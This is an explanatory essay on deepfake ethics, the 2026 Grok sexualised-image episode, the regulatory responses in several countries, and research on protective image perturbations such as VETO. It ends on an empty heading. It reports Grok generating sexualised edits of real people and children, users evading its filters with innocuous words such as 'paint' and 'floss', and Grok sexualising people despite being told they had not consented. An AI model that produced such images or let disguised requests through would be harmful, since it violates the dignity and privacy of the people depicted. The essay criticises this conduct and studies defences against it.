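People often react to deepfake pornography with immediate disapproval, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), a philosophy blog, observes. Carl Öhman asked in 2020 whether they can justify that reaction without also condemning sexual fantasy. In his example, a man takes videos that a woman has posted online and uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that she can never find out and that nobody else can ever see the result. Öhman then sets out three claims:

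1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
3. If the person can never find out and nobody else can ever see the deepfake, it does not differ from a fantasy in any way that matters morally.

Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. The greater effort of making a deepfake does not resolve the conflict, since an elaborate fantasy can also take effort and software can make a fake in seconds. The risk of files leaking does not resolve it either, because the example rules out leaks.

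Öhman answers that the verdict depends on how much of the context one considers, which he calls the *level of abstraction*. Considered alone, the man's deepfake is no worse than a fantasy, but it belongs to a practice in which men make and trade sexual fakes of women, and that practice degrades women as a group. Fantasising, which people of all sexes do, is not a practice of that kind. He compares the practice to a heap of sand, which remains a heap whichever single grain someone removes. Likewise, the practice would still be harmful and wrong with one video fewer.

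This answer resolves the contradiction, but it implies that the woman in the example has no complaint of her own and only shares one that belongs to women generally. It also makes it hard to condemn a private deepfake of a powerful man, which is why Kirkpatrick rejects it as a full explanation.

Kirkpatrick instead argues that the deepfake differs from the fantasy. A fantasy stays in the mind of the person having it, even if a yearbook photograph prompted it. The deepfake exists outside the man's mind, and he made it by using the woman's features without permission. Benn's account supports the same conclusion, since the man produced a sexual image from a photograph of her.

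It is less clear why existing outside someone's mind should matter so much. A man who writes a sexual fantasy about a colleague in a locked diary has also put it outside his mind, but most people would probably think he had done nothing worse than if he had only imagined it. Öhman considers a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen that day, then destroys the pictures. Öhman suspects that this may be merely creepy, because drawing such pictures is not a common tool of oppression. Kirkpatrick's category of depiction seems to excuse the drawings too, though for a different reason. Anyone who finds the drawings as bad as the deepfake has reason to doubt both explanations.

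Kirkpatrick concedes that some people see a private deepfake as a technological extension of fantasy, and calls the disagreement "a genuine intuition stalemate". He intends his argument to explain the wrong to people who already believe there is one.

Young (2026) argues in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* that people have a claim against others simulating them without permission. The title refers to a *Star Trek* episode in which an engineer secretly builds interactive simulations of his colleagues, including a sexualised version of the ship's counsellor. They react with embarrassment, anger and concern for him when they find out. Young argues that the strength of the claim varies. The infringement is comparatively weak if someone uses a simulation once in private and deletes it, and the person simulated never finds out. It is more serious if someone keeps, shares or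 sells the simulation, or uses it where one person has power over the other.

Young's argument is about simulations that can converse, so it applies to photographs only by analogy. Still, treating the wrong as a matter of degree fits the private case better than a simple yes or no. On this view, the woman has some complaint about the deleted picture, but a weaker one than if her whole office had seen it.

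### An edit deleted at home and an edit labelled as fake

Suppose a man uses an AI photo editor to undress a colleague in a photograph, looks at the result and deletes it. Öhman's guarantees do not hold here. If the editor is a hosted service, the photograph and his request went to the toolmaker's servers, and deleting the picture from his phone does not remove them from those servers. If the editor runs on his own machine, he could still have kept the file, or someone else could have found it. He may also think of the picture when he sees her at work.

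He has therefore exposed her, without asking her, to a risk that a fantasy would not have created. This gives even someone who thinks Öhman's perfectly sealed deepfake is harmless a good reason not to make the picture. The philosophical stalemate also matters less in practice, because hardly anyone who makes such an edit can offer the guarantees in the example.

Suppose the man tries a different safeguard and posts the picture labelled "AI-generated". Viewers know it is fake, as with the pictures that Grok users requested in public, but the colleague still has to face people who have seen it, and she may have to talk about it when she would rather not. The label removes De Ruiter's concern about deception but not her concern about the woman's objection. Kirkpatrick adds that a forger who admits to the forgery has still forged the signature. The accounts agree far more about a labelled sexualised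 edit that someone shares than about the deleted one.

### What people find acceptable

Much of this debate relies on claims about what most people think, and Öhman acknowledged that he had no data for his claim about private deepfakes. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised AI pictures on X, summarises some later evidence. A 2024 US survey found strong opposition to both making and sharing intimate AI images of people without their consent, especially images showing sexual acts. Attitudes also varied with the respondent's gender, the creator's relationship to the person shown and the respondent's views on sexual consent.

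The opposition to making such images suggests that people object to more than the images' circulation. But it does not settle Öhman's dilemma, because people who hear that someone has made a sexual image of them may reasonably expect it to spread, and their disapproval may partly reflect that fear.

Disapproval is not universal. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Many replies offered support or moral reflection, but others played down the harm or showed fascination with the technology. Reddit commenters are not a representative sample, so the study does not show how common these attitudes are.

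*I'm happy even though it's not real* reports a dislike of altered faces. For ordinary edits, this is only weak evidence that the person pictured is wronged, because people can dislike a changed face without thinking that whoever changed it did something wrong.

### Slimming a friend, inventing a rally, erasing a partner

Benn notes that Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and narrowed waists, and manuals of the period recommended it. A sitter who paid for a flattering portrait may well have welcomed this, but a woman who finds that a friend has narrowed her waist in a posted holiday photo never agreed to the change.

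The harm depends on how the woman in the picture takes it. She might be pleased, or she might conclude that her friend is ashamed to be seen with her. De Ruiter's account handles this variation well, because it makes the wrong depend on whether this particular woman would object to this portrayal. If her friend knows that she hates such retouching, posting the picture wrongs her even if it brings her compliments. Kirkpatrick's account is stricter because it requires actual permission, even from someone who would have agreed. That seems too strict for a small change between close friends who retouch each other's pictures all the time.

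Arguments about degrading women have some relevance to edited holiday photos, though they were not developed for them. Slimming one friend in a photo does little by itself, but many such edits may add to the pressure on women to look a certain way. Like Öhman's answer to the dilemma, this identifies a problem with the practice but does not explain the friend's own complaint.

Benn's argument depends more on how someone uses the picture. She suggests that some non-sexual uses also require consent, such as advertising a product or illustrating a news story about obesity. On this view, a newspaper that widened the friend's waist for such a story would wrong her, even if she had posted the original photograph herself.

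Suppose someone adds a neighbour to the crowd at a political rally and posts the picture. She could lose customers or friends over it. She may also have to talk about her politics, and if she privately supports the cause, she would have to choose between revealing it and lying, like de Rossi in the imagined case. De Ruiter would object that the picture portrays her as she does not wish to appear, and Kirkpatrick that it attributes to her something she never did. Only the arguments about sex and gender do not apply here.

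A label helps the neighbour much more than it helps the target of a sexualised edit, because most of the damage to the neighbour comes from people believing that she attended. Even with a label, she may still object to having her face used to promote a cause. If the joker just keeps the picture on his phone, her complaint is very weak.

Erasing a former partner is the hardest case for theories about likeness, because no likeness remains. A woman who removes her ex-boyfriend from her holiday photographs attributes no action to him and uses his face less than the original photographs did. The edited pictures still have a weak form of Benn's link to the source photograph, but this use would not normally require the ex-boyfriend's consent. If she keeps the originals or he has copies, it is difficult to find any wrong, even if he would be hurt to learn of the edit.

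The answer changes if the edit takes something from him. Suppose the couple have a daughter, and the mother erases him from every picture in the family's only album and deletes the originals. The girl may grow up without a photograph of her father holding her as a baby, and he loses the record too. His complaint is about that loss, and it would be just as strong if the mother had cut him out of prints with scissors.

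## Who must obtain consent: users, toolmakers and the law

A user usually knows whose picture they are editing and can often ask that person first. The company hosting the editor doesn't know who is in the photograph or what they have agreed to, but it can refuse the request. Either can prevent an edit that wrongs someone, and each can blame the other for failing to. Regulators had to divide responsibility between them in 2026, after X users used its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in images on an enormous scale.

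### The Grok episode

xAI develops Grok, and its sister company X Corp. operates X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports an investigation of both companies and gives a detailed account of what happened.

People could reach Grok's image tools through a chatbot inside X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a conversation on X. With the first two, nobody else saw the result unless the user shared it. @Grok posted its pictures in the conversation, where anyone reading could see them.

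@Grok began generating pictures in March 2025 and editing existing ones about a month later. In July, xAI switched to a new model, Grok Imagine, which better preserved the face in the source photograph. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took users to the standalone editor, so they no longer had to save a stranger's photograph and upload it somewhere else to edit it. They could then post the result on X.

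The wave of sexualised edits followed within days. The companies blamed "adversarial users" who got past the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". On 28 December the companies began investigating, and the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls, whose ages the post gave as an estimated 12 to 16.

xAI introduced the main technical restrictions more than ten days later. On 8 January 2026, it blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limited the account's image tool to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other two versions of Grok on 14 January. A subscription may help a company trace a user, but it does not show that the person in the picture agreed. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X also said Grok would stop undressing real people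 in places where this is illegal. Under that rule, a woman's protection depends on local law rather than her wishes.

The restrictions did not end the problem. A few weeks later, the UK government said in a press release that the function had been removed, but in March X Corp. told the Canadian investigators only that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, without giving the total. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when the user had told it that those people did not consent.

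### Why the estimates of its scale differ

The Canadian report cites several estimates of how many pictures Grok made. News reports put the rate at more than 6,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour by 8 January, and the total since 29 December at 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analysed over 20,000 Grok pictures made between 25 December and 1 January and found that more than half showed people in minimal attire. X Corp. said it had removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from users in Canada.

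At 6,000 pictures an hour, 11 days would produce about 1.6 million, which roughly matches the lower total. The Center's estimate for the same days works out at more than 11,000 an hour, so a difference in period cannot explain the gap. Differences in definition and sampling probably explain it. The Center scaled up from a random sample of 20,000 images and counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. A stricter definition would give a lower total from the same sample.

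AI Forensics found that about 2% of the pictures in its sample showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whereas children appear in less than 1% of the Center's 3 million sexualised pictures. The two percentages are hard to compare because AI Forensics included 18-year-olds and its sample was not limited to sexualised pictures. AI Forensics also found that the share of pictures with people in minimal attire had dropped to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January. This is the best public evidence that the first restrictions worked, though the share could also have fallen because people made more pictures of other things.

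X Corp.'s figure of 126 is so much smaller because it covers one country and counts only removals made in response to reports. Many people never learn that a stranger has edited their photograph, so they never report it. xAI gave no figure for the standalone app and said it had no reliable way to produce one. Outside researchers cannot easily produce one either, because the app's users can keep their pictures private.

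A count based only on finished pictures cannot show how many of the people in them were real, or how many had agreed. The Canadian Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, took no position on the exact number. He only needed to establish that Grok had made such pictures, which neither company denied.

### What the Canadian Commissioner decided

Dufresne opened his investigation on 15 January 2026 and published his findings on 11 June. He applied PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, which requires consent for handling personal information. Even with consent, a company's purpose must be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

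Dufresne first had to decide whether a fake picture counts as personal information, which PIPEDA defines as "information about an identifiable individual". He decided that it does, even though someone might argue that a picture of a woman undressed by Grok contains no information about her because Grok invented the body. He reasoned that the picture appears to be about her, and that inaccurate information about a person is still that person's information. On his reading, Canadian privacy law therefore covers invented scenes, which Nissenbaum's theory of privacy may not.

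He then asked what kind of consent the companies needed. Canadian law sometimes accepts implied consent, but his office's guidelines generally call for express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if it leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. One of these is enough, and he found all three:

- Sexual pictures are sensitive, and young people's information is especially so.
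- Someone who posts a holiday photo for friends and family does not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual one, and in some cases someone else posted the photo.
- The pictures can damage a person's reputation and mental health, cost them a job or expose them to blackmail.

Under the same test, implied consent would probably be enough for a milder edit such as brightening a group photo, which meets none of the three conditions. Using a photo of a friend with her figure slimmed in an advertisement might well go beyond what she could reasonably expect, in which case the user would need her express consent.

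Neither company had any process for asking the people in the pictures for consent. Both said they did not have to obtain it because "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. They argued that the user who types a request is the one collecting and using the photograph. They added that users make these pictures for personal or artistic purposes, so PIPEDA's consent rules would not apply to the companies.

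Dufresne replied that although users supply the prompt and the photograph, the companies collect both, as their own privacy policies state. The companies also built the tool, host it, and offer it as part of a business. He therefore held them accountable for its output and required them to ensure valid consent.

The companies' argument has some force, since a camera manufacturer does not need the consent of everyone its customers photograph. But xAI did more than sell equipment. It was closer to a portrait studio that paints a stranger naked from a customer's snapshot and, in the case of @Grok, hangs the painting in the window. The customer's choice of subject does not excuse the studio. The argument would have been even harder to make for Meta's Muse Image, which itself took the photographs from people's Instagram accounts.

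Dufresne's reply seems to cover far more than sexualised edits, though. Every hosted editor collects the photographs its users upload, so the same reasoning would make a toolmaker responsible for the consent of each bystander in a beach picture. Implied consent would make this manageable for harmless edits, but the investigation did not have to determine the limits of implied consent.

The second requirement, an appropriate purpose, involved four factors that come from a Canadian court case about the telecoms company Telus:

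1. *How sensitive is the information?* Dufresne had already found it highly sensitive.
2. *Does the company have a legitimate need?* He accepted a genuine business interest in offering an image editor, but not one that can make sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent.
3. *Could the company achieve the same end with less intrusion, at comparable cost?* He thought so, if it had built strong safeguards before launch instead of adding them afterwards.
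4. *Is the loss of privacy proportionate to the benefit?* He found that the harm clearly outweighed it.

Under the fourth factor, Dufresne conceded that checking consent might be "difficult or even impractical" on a general social network or a free chatbot. A user could upload a forged permission as easily as a photograph. He did not excuse the companies, because they had created the difficulty when they chose how to build and release the tool. In his view, a toolmaker that cannot check consent must stop the tool from making the pictures.

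A block that works without checking consent will also refuse adults who would agree to a sexualised edit of themselves, even though the companies' terms did not seem to formally rule out such edits. For sexual pictures, this seems a minor drawback given the harm the block is meant to prevent, but the same argument is much weaker for ordinary editing. A toolmaker that cannot check whether Tom agreed to the removal of a stain from his shirt has no comparable reason to refuse.

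The investigators also examined the companies' risk assessments. xAI had considered that people might use the model for sexual exploitation, but it rated even the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk. It did not assess @Grok separately, reasoning that the account only gave access to existing functions. Dufresne objected that the effect on privacy was different, because @Grok published its results to everyone in the conversation. X Corp. later updated its own assessment, saying the events of December showed that its incident response was effective. Dufresne disagreed, citing the delay in introducing the technical restrictions.

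He recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine immediately, until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. He also asked for a formal process for anticipating privacy problems, annual independent audits, regular monitoring for sexualised deepfakes, and a progress report on user warnings and complaint handling. The companies rejected his conclusions and refused to suspend the tool. They accepted the other recommendations, promised quarterly reports with evidence, and described new measures, including better detection of requests to remove clothing.

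Dufresne welcomed these steps but found that the companies had not yet shown that the measures worked, so he upheld the complaint and left it unresolved. He could not force a suspension. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) notes that current law gives him no power to issue orders. He has asked for the power to issue them and to impose fines.

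Dufresne limited his findings to sexualised deepfakes because of the particular risks they carry, so he made no finding about edits that slim someone or place them at a rally.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026. It is examining whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act, not whether X obtained anyone's consent. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that illegal content will appear on them, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Consent matters indirectly, because its absence is part of what makes an intimate image illegal.

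Ofcom's investigation covers less than the Canadian one. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reports that it leaves out Grok's developer. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that illegal images made in the separate Grok app are beyond Ofcom's reach, since a picture that a chatbot makes for one person falls outside the Act. A man who used the app to undress a colleague in a photo and kept the result would therefore be outside the case. UK ministers have said they will bring chatbots like Grok within the Act.

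Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X on 14 October to concentrate on illegal content, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts without age checks could still access pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom then set aside the duties on children's access without ruling on them.

In early December 2026, nearly eleven months after Ofcom opened its investigation into X, the case was still open and Ofcom had imposed no penalty. It had promised a further update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

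### Removing pictures, punishing their makers and banning the tools

Legislators have approached intimate images in three main ways. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, deals mostly with publication. It criminalizes publishing intimate pictures of identifiable people, including realistic fakes, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

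A removal duty helps someone who has found the picture, but by then other people may have seen or saved it. Searching for identical copies also works less well for fakes made with generative editors than for a leaked photograph, because anyone with the original snapshot can make a new fake that matches none of the old ones. The Act does not cover a picture that its maker never publishes.

British law now makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of another person without their consent, as Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* describes. Parliament passed the offence in 2025, but it came into force only in early February 2026, after the Grok controversy. A second offence covers asking someone else to make such an image. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers confirmed the plan to make both priority offences under the Online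 Safety Act, the category on which platforms must act most firmly.

The creation offence does not require sharing, so it covers a man who edits a photograph to undress a colleague and then deletes the result, whatever philosophers conclude about private fantasy. Such cases are hard to enforce because the colleague will probably never know, and the police have little evidence unless the toolmaker kept a record.

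Britain has also legislated against the tools. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes an offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a tool that generates purported intimate images. *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, says the offence applies to individuals as well as companies, and that the same Act introduces a 48-hour removal duty like the American one. The Act became law on 29 April 2026 but takes effect in stages, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says only some provisions started on 29 June. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the tool offences in October, which suggests that they were in force or nearly in force by then.

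In September, Ofcom (2026) warned tech firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on undressing tools to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Philosophers set very similar conditions for valid consent. The consent must also be for that particular generation or alteration, so posing nude once does not count as consent to a new nude picture.

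The ban divides responsibility between toolmakers and users. A toolmaker breaks it by offering a system meant for such pictures, or a general editor that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Based on the Canadian findings, Grok would probably have failed this second test in early January. A toolmaker whose product is meant to make intimate pictures needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. The rule therefore puts the burden of proof where Dufresne put it, but only for services built for that purpose, while other toolmakers must prevent the pictures.

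A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's rules for users also exclude people acting in a purely personal capacity. Private users therefore fall mainly under national criminal law, and the ban chiefly restricts the companies that supply their tools.

The EU ban covers only pictures that reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so an edit that puts a classmate in a bikini may be lawful under it. Some of the many pictures of people in minimal attire from the Grok episode would also fall outside the ban. It also exempts changes to an existing intimate picture that do not make it more explicit, and the regulation gives a new background as an example. Someone could take a nude photograph that a woman sent to her partner and change the background to her own office, which would expose no more of her body but make the picture far more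 damaging.

Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that enforcement falls mainly to national authorities, which can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover. The ban had little visible effect on its first day. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament that found nine of the ten leading undressing sites still online that afternoon. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one site that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the group, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One afternoon is too short to judge the law, but the count shows that those nine sites had not closed voluntarily in the months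 since the EU adopted it. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading.

### Rights over one's likeness

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a right over one's own likeness to copyright law. The draft would bar people from publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of another person's face, body or voice without that person's consent, except for satire and caricature. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death. The law was planned to take effect on 31 March 2026, though parliament could change both the date and the terms.

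The draft covers ordinary edits that laws on intimate images do not. A woman could object to a fake picture of herself, fully clothed, at a political rally without having to prove that it damaged her reputation. The draft would also give relatives of dead people a legal basis they often lack for objecting to an advertisement.

But it applies to sharing with the public, so it does not cover a picture that someone keeps to themselves. It is also unclear how it would apply to a small change to a real photograph. If someone narrows a friend's waist in a photo, she still appears mostly as the camera recorded her, and a court would have to decide whether the result is an imitation of her or just a retouched picture.

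The four approaches give quite different answers to the same edits:

| Edit made without consent | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | UK creation offence | EU tool ban | Danish draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing a colleague, then deleting the picture | No | Yes | Toolmaker, if safeguards are inadequate | No |
| Posting that picture | Yes | Yes | Toolmaker, if safeguards are inadequate | Yes |
| Posting a holiday photo with a friend's waist slimmed | No | No | No | Unclear |
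| Posting a realistic picture of a neighbour at a rally she never attended | No | No | No | Yes |
| Erasing a former partner from a family album | No | No | No | No |

Older laws cover some of the remaining cases. The neighbour may be able to sue for defamation, but only if appearing at the rally would lower her in other people's eyes. Many US states let people object when a business uses their likeness to sell something. That would help an actor whose face is used to advertise skincare, but not a schoolboy whose classmates have edited a photo to make him look fat. The EU has also required labels on deepfakes since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but labelling an image does not replace getting consent from the person in it.

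Privacy law could reach further. Dufresne's reasoning about false pictures does not depend on their being sexual, and a hosted editor collects a photograph of a rally in the same way as any other photograph. A regulator could ask whether a toolmaker had valid consent to put the neighbour in the crowd. But it would have trouble saying what the toolmaker should have done, because a request to add a woman to a crowd looks the same whether she is a neighbour who would be horrified or the user's sister, who missed the rally and asked to be included.

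For most ordinary edits, the user has to obtain consent, because only the user is likely to know who is in the photo and how to reach them. This argument is based on who is able to ask rather than on law, and in most places no law enforces it. It also assumes that users will ask. Lena can message Karl before she removes him from the wedding album, but if she doesn't, the editing software will still remove him, and he may find out only when Maya shows him the album.

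## Whether unwanted edits can be blocked

The editor cannot refuse Lena's request for lack of Karl's consent if it has only the wedding photograph, which does not show whether he agreed. The wording of the request may not show this either. Suppose a woman about to start chemotherapy asks her sister to edit her profile photo to show her without hair. A classmate who wants to mock her could upload the same photo and type the same request. A rule based only on the photo and the request must therefore allow both edits or refuse both.

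Toolmakers can look for other evidence of consent, such as a statement from the user or a register of people's wishes, although the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a free chatbot. Toolmakers mostly refuse instead the kinds of edits that few people would want made to photos of themselves.

### What hosted editors refuse

OpenAI checks each image request at several points. A language model first compares the request with company policy and can refuse it. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded photo, separately and together, because an innocent photo and an innocent-sounding request can together produce a malicious edit. The second model also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

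OpenAI tested these safeguards with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With one of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, the system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, while 0.52% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. The rest produced harmless pictures. In a mixed category that includes compromising pictures of real people, the system blocked 23.9% of prompts and missed 1.64%. Excluding prompts that produced harmless pictures, about one in 170 sexual prompts got through, compared with one in 16 in the mixed category. The mixed category also covers religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards, so its results are only a rough guide to how well the system blocks edits of real people. The test also measured policy violations, not whether the people pictured had consented.

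OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban non-consensual intimate content and the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Outside intimate content, the likeness rule requires consent only when an edit might mislead people. For example, a user can turn a friend into a cartoon without asking, but needs a neighbour's consent to make a realistic picture of her at a rally she never attended.

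The acceptable use policy that Grok's maker introduced in August has a stricter rule on sexualised edits (SpaceXSI, 2026). It bans undressing real people or altering their likeness to show them in a sexual context, even with their consent. It also bans deceptive impersonation and portraying someone "in a false light". Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes even broader wording from the company for its January block on the Grok account, covering "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Read literally, this would stop a swimmer from tidying the background of her own race photo.

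Software can enforce a rule only if it can detect violations. A monitoring model can recognise nudity, but it cannot determine whether a person shown at a rally was actually there, so refusals do little to prevent unwanted edits that look ordinary.

### Letting people control their likeness

OpenAI has also tried giving depicted people a direct say. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, published in March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, described a move away from blanket refusals. BGR quoted her on a new opt-out list for anyone the company's models could depict. Like Meta's opt-out for Muse Image, the list required depicted people to opt out themselves. It also suited celebrities best, since a model may be able to depict them from a name alone, whereas a private person usually appears only because someone has uploaded her photo.

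OpenAI's video app Sora went further. *Creating with Sora safely* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how people could register their face and voice as a "character", choose who could use it and withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included their character, including other users' drafts, and limit major changes to their appearance. These controls provided much of what valid consent requires, such as a defined scope and a way to find out about each use. For photos of people who had not registered, however, users only had to attest that they had consent, and a dishonest user could easily lie. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026.

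Google relies on the account holder for permission, although the generated pictures may show relatives and friends. In April 2026, heise reported in *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* that Gemini could generate images of people close to a user once the user had given it access to their photo library. According to Android Authority, the labels that users have already given to people in their photos help Gemini find the right faces.

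People can complain to Google if someone has used Gemini to alter their likeness without consent. They must be adults, pass a selfie check and upload the picture, and the complaint form rejects any file that Google's system does not recognise as its own output. Google may then restrict the account of the user who made the picture, but removing the picture requires a separate request.

### Changing the photograph before sharing it

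None of these safeguards applies to an open-weight editor on a user's own computer, so Grebe and colleagues alter the photograph itself. Their method, VETO, adds a *protective perturbation*, a small change meant to make later edits fail. The photo's owner uses the editor's parameters to calculate the change and publishes only the altered copy. The owner cannot predict what edits someone else will later request for that copy.

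The change can move each colour value by at most ε on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The researchers tested values of ε from 4 to 32. With ε = 4, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124, a difference that is hard to see.

VETO looks for pixel changes that disrupt the attention tying the output to the source by spreading it across the whole photograph. An output patch that should become an eye then receives a blend of eye, hair, wall and sky, which contains too little detail to rebuild the face.

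To write this down, let A_ij be the share of its attention that token i gives to token j, let c be the output tokens and let x be the source tokens. VETO maximises

L = H(c→x) + H(x→c), where H(a→b) = −Σ A_ij log A_ij, summed over every i in a and every j in b.

H is a form of entropy, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly. Suppose an output token gives 60% of its attention to the source photograph. If one patch receives that entire 60%, the token adds −0.6 × ln 0.6, or about 0.31, to H(c→x). If 1,024 patches share it equally, the token adds about 4.5. The second term, H(x→c), is computed the same way from the attention that source tokens give to the output.

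Because the owner does not know what edit will be requested, VETO uses an empty request. It also needs a stand-in for the half-finished output, so it blends the photograph with noise, much as training does. It then calculates which small pixel changes would raise L, applies them and trims any that exceed the limit. A hundred rounds of this for FLUX.2 take about 70 seconds and 34 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre graphics processor, so few people could do this on a phone or an ordinary laptop.

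### Results on VetoBench

Grebe and colleagues built VetoBench, a test set of 300 editing tasks on synthetic pictures. A third are harmless, such as putting a party hat on a cat. Another third would damage someone's reputation, for instance by adding a suspicious object to an innocent scene, and the rest add graphic violence. Each group has 50 closed-frame and 50 open-frame edits. The researchers generated more than 1,000 candidates and kept only those that two of them independently approved.

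An edit counted as successful if it carried out the request, kept the subject's identity, changed nothing else important and had no major visual defects. An AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and one of ten human raters judged each result. The human raters did not know which protection the picture had.

The researchers compared VETO with three earlier methods. PhotoGuard changes a photo so that the editor encodes it more like a plain grey image, while EditShield pushes the encoding away from that of the original. The method in *DeContext as Defense* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2025) reduces the attention that the output gives to the source. The table shows the percentage of edits judged successful, first by the AI judge and then by the human raters.

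| Protection | FLUX.2, closed-frame | FLUX.2, open-frame | FIBO-Edit, closed-frame | FIBO-Edit, open-frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 / 89 | 83 / 89 | 67 / 86 | 49 / 59 |
| PhotoGuard | 18 / 11 | 6 / 7 | 35 / 59 | 28 / 41 |
| EditShield | 6 / 13 | 5 / 6 | 11 / 38 | 25 / 29 |
| DeContext | 21 / 38 | 42 / 51 | 5 / 20 | 25 / 35 |
| VETO | 1 / 1 | 6 / 7 | 5 / 13 | 15 / 17 |

Each method ran at the limit (ε) that best balanced blocked edits against visible damage to the photo. On FLUX.2, that limit was 4 for VETO, 8 for EditShield, 12 for PhotoGuard and 32 for DeContext. EditShield did about as well as VETO on open-frame FLUX.2 edits, but it distorted the photo roughly three times as much on a measure of perceived difference. When every method used ε = 4, the AI judge passed 6% of open-frame FLUX.2 edits with VETO, 23% with EditShield, 39% with PhotoGuard and 66% with DeContext.

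The comparison puts DeContext at a slight disadvantage because it ran for 100 rounds instead of its usual 800. In a smaller test on 30 pictures, the full 800 rounds cut successful FLUX.2 edits from 40% to 7% at ε = 32, though with much more visible distortion. VETO also reached 7% on those pictures, at ε = 4 and with 100 rounds.

VETO also did well on 40 real photographs, cutting the success rate of FLUX.2 edits from 75% to 2.5%. Giving an attacker five attempts at each VetoBench edit instead of one only slightly raised the share of edits that succeeded at least once, from 3% to 7%.

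Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, argue that DeContext shifts attention in the wrong direction. A token's attention always adds up to 1, so reducing its attention to the photograph leaves more for the request, and the editor can still generate the requested scene with a person who only loosely resembles the original. For the person in the photograph, a picture of a stranger is usually a much smaller problem than a picture of herself, unless the caption or setting identifies her. Their method instead concentrates attention on the photograph in the network's early layers, so the editor tends to return a copy rather than an edit. Across two editors and two sets of pictures, it cut successful edits from 81% to 24%, while DeContext cut them to 43%. But on full-body pictures in FIBO-Edit, 56% of edits still succeeded. The study did not compare the method with VETO.

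VetoBench has no category for sexualised edits, and good results on other edits may not carry over to them. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested PhotoGuard and three other protections against such edits, using pictures of synthetic adults and an older editor. Only one method protected the pictures well, and only when the defender knew in advance exactly which part the attacker would change. The study also found that the pixel comparisons often used to score protections are almost no help in predicting whether the person ends up undressed.

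### Where protection fails

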